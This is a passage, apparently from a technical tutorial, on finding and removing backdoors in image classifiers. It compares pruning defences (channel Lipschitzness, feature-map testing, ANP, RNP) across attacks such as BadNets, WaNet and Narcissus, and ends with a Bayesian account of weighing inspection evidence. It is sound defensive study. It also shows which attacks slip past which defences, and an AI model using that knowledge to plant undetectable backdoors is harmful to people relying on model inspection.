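*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* selects channels from the weights, with no images at all. It estimates how much each channel's output could change when its input changes, and removes channel $k$ if

$$\sigma(W_k) > \mu + u\,s$$

Here $\sigma(W_k)$ measures the largest effect of the channel's weights, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its values across the layer, and $u$ is usually 3. For a greyscale first-layer filter, $\sigma(W_k)$ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. It is 0.81 for the invented upright-stroke filter and 1.90 for the trigger-dedicated one.

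Whether the method removes the trigger-dedicated filter depends on the other filters' scores. Suppose the other 15 filters have an average score of 0.81. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the layer's threshold is 1.72 and the method removes the dedicated filter, but if it is 0.3, the threshold rises to 2.05 and the filter stays. A filter's score also depends on the scale of its weights, which can change without affecting the network's predictions.

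In the paper's tests of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.03% to 93.36%. Pruning worked much less well in later tests by other researchers. For a BadNets patch, the original paper reports an attack success rate of 1.4% after pruning, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured 49% in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, and Huang and Bu measured 95%.

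The share of poisoned images probably doesn't explain the gap, because the original paper tried 1%, 5% and 10% and the attack's success rate after pruning never exceeded 6.4%. The studies used different training schedules, and Huang and Bu used PreActResNet-18 instead of ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues warn that new methods are often tested on too few models and datasets, and that differences in settings make comparisons unfair. A single successful pruning result is therefore weak evidence that large weights generally mark the channels responsible for a backdoor.

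### Feature-map testing

Huang and Bu's feature-map testing (FMT) tries to find which channels can cause errors. For each channel, it slightly alters clean images in the direction that changes that channel's map most, then measures the network's accuracy on them. It sets the weights of the channels whose altered images gave the lowest accuracy to zero and retrains the network on clean images.

Retraining alone is a useful control here, because it shows how much of the repair would have happened without zeroing any channels.

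| Attack success rate on CIFAR-10 (%) | Before repair | Retraining alone | FMT with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 97.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Blended picture | 99.9 | 95.6 | 6.4 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.4 | 77.9 | 1.9 |
| SSBA (different trigger for each image) | 98.8 | 71.6 | 2.9 |
| WaNet | 98.8 | 22.3 | 1.4 |
| Average | 98.8 | 53.8 | 2.9 |

For the BadNets patch, retraining alone worked as well, so the result provides no evidence that the zeroed channels carried the backdoor. For the blended picture, zeroing seems to have caused most of the effect. A stricter control would zero the same number of randomly chosen channels and retrain in the same way.

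Huang and Bu also checked whether their method found the right channels. They ranked all the channels by how much the trigger changed their activation and counted the top 10% as backdoor channels. FMT found 83% of these in the BadNets network, compared with 43% for fine-pruning and 17% for channel-Lipschitzness pruning. However, a benign network also has a top 10%, so being in this group shows only that a channel responds more strongly to the trigger than others do. In the network with the blended picture, FMT found only 41% of the top group, yet the attack mostly stopped working. The other channels may not have been necessary for the attack, or retraining may have removed their effect.

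### Twelve attacks and the channels behind them

Xu and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks against four pruning methods, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Besides fine-pruning and channel-Lipschitzness pruning, they used ANP, which identifies neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights, and RNP, which exposes backdoor neurons by making the network unlearn and then recover its ordinary task. These are the results for six of the attacks.

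| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | Channel-Lipschitzness | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| Blended picture | 100 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 58.0 |
| WaNet | 99.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Label-consistent | 100 | 93.6 | 24.4 | 0.4 | 33.6 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 |
| Adap-blend | 99.7 | 95.5 | 67.7 | 99.6 | 1.6 |

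Each of the 12 attacks fell below a 60% success rate, the paper's threshold for failing to resist, under at least one pruning method. But no single method worked on all of them, and fine-pruning left six attacks above 90%. Pruning that worked sometimes also hurt clean accuracy. For example, RNP reduced Adap-blend's success rate to 1.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to the test an inspector needs. Xu and colleagues used the real triggers to measure trigger activation change, then set the weights of the most responsive channels to zero. For all ten attacks they tried this on, some cut-off removed most of the backdoor's effect while clean accuracy stayed high. Narcissus was one of the ten, although three of the four pruning methods had barely affected it, apparently because the right channels were hard to find without the trigger.

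This is good evidence that strongly responding channels can cause the misclassification, but it is not conclusive because the researchers judged each cut-off by its effect on the attack and report no control in which they removed the same number of channels with similar activity on clean images. They did plot the trigger activation change for both benign and backdoored networks, and it was substantially higher in the backdoored ones. But these plots show 512 channels late in the network, and the first layer may not show the same difference.

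### How much each result should change the inspector's mind

How strongly a result supports a backdoor depends on how often it also appears in benign models. Suppose that 5% of the models an inspector receives are backdoored. If $R$ is a test result, the probability of a backdoor after seeing it is

$$\Pr(\text{backdoor} \mid R) = \frac{0.05\,\Pr(R \mid \text{backdoor})}{0.05\,\Pr(R \mid \text{backdoor}) + 0.95\,\Pr(R \mid \text{benign})}$$

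As an invented example, suppose a bright spot appears over the trigger in 95% of backdoored models and 90% of benign ones. A behavioural result, such as a high attack success rate for the trigger but not for control patches, appears in 99% of backdoored models and 1% of benign ones. Among 10,000 models, these rates would give the following counts.

| Result | Backdoored models with it, out of 500 | Benign models with it, out of 9,500 | Probability of a backdoor |
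|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot over the trigger | 475 | 8,550 | 5.3% |
| Behavioural result | 495 | 95 | 84% |

The bright spot barely changes the probability that the model is backdoored, because many benign models have one too. The behavioural result raises that probability from 5% to 84%, since very few benign models produce it.

The 84% figure assumes that the inspector has the right trigger. Suppose the inspector guesses the trigger correctly for only one backdoored model in five, and a wrong guess gives a positive result as rarely as a test on a benign model does. A positive result then raises the probability of a backdoor from 5% to 52%. A negative result lowers it only to 4.1%, because when the attack fails on a backdoored model, the most likely reason is that the inspector used the wrong pattern.

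The 1% false-alarm rate for benign models also needs evidence. An inspector would have to test about 300 benign models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%. After only 19 such tests, the true rate could still be as high as 15%. At that rate, a positive behavioural result would raise the probability of a backdoor only to 26%, even with the right trigger.

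### What each pattern justifies

| Observed pattern | Justified conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Bright spot over the trigger in the suspect model, with no benign comparison | A filter responds to the trigger | Run the same images through several benign models |
| Similar spots in the benign models | The response is ordinary; the model may or may not have a backdoor | Compare attack success rates |
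| One channel responds far more strongly than any benign channel, and more to the trigger than to control patches | The model has probably learned an unusual response | Measure attack success rate, then ablate the channel |
| Trigger works in the suspect model but not in benign ones, and control patches fail in both | The trigger changes the output, and a backdoor is likely | Reject the model, or ablate channels to find the cause |
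| Ablating one channel stops the attack and restores correct labels, clean accuracy holds, and ablating control channels does little | The attack depends on that channel | Copy its triggered map into clean runs |
| Ablation lowers both attack success rate and clean accuracy | The channel matters to the ordinary task; its role in the attack is unclear | Copy its clean map into triggered runs |
| Ablation leaves the attack success rate unchanged | The attack doesn't need that channel by itself | Measure the score difference and ablate groups of channels |
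| The channel's triggered map gives clean images the attacker's label | That response is enough to cause the misclassification | Repeat on new images |
| The suspected trigger changes no predictions | That pattern doesn't activate a backdoor on the tested images | Try other positions and patterns, or trigger inversion |
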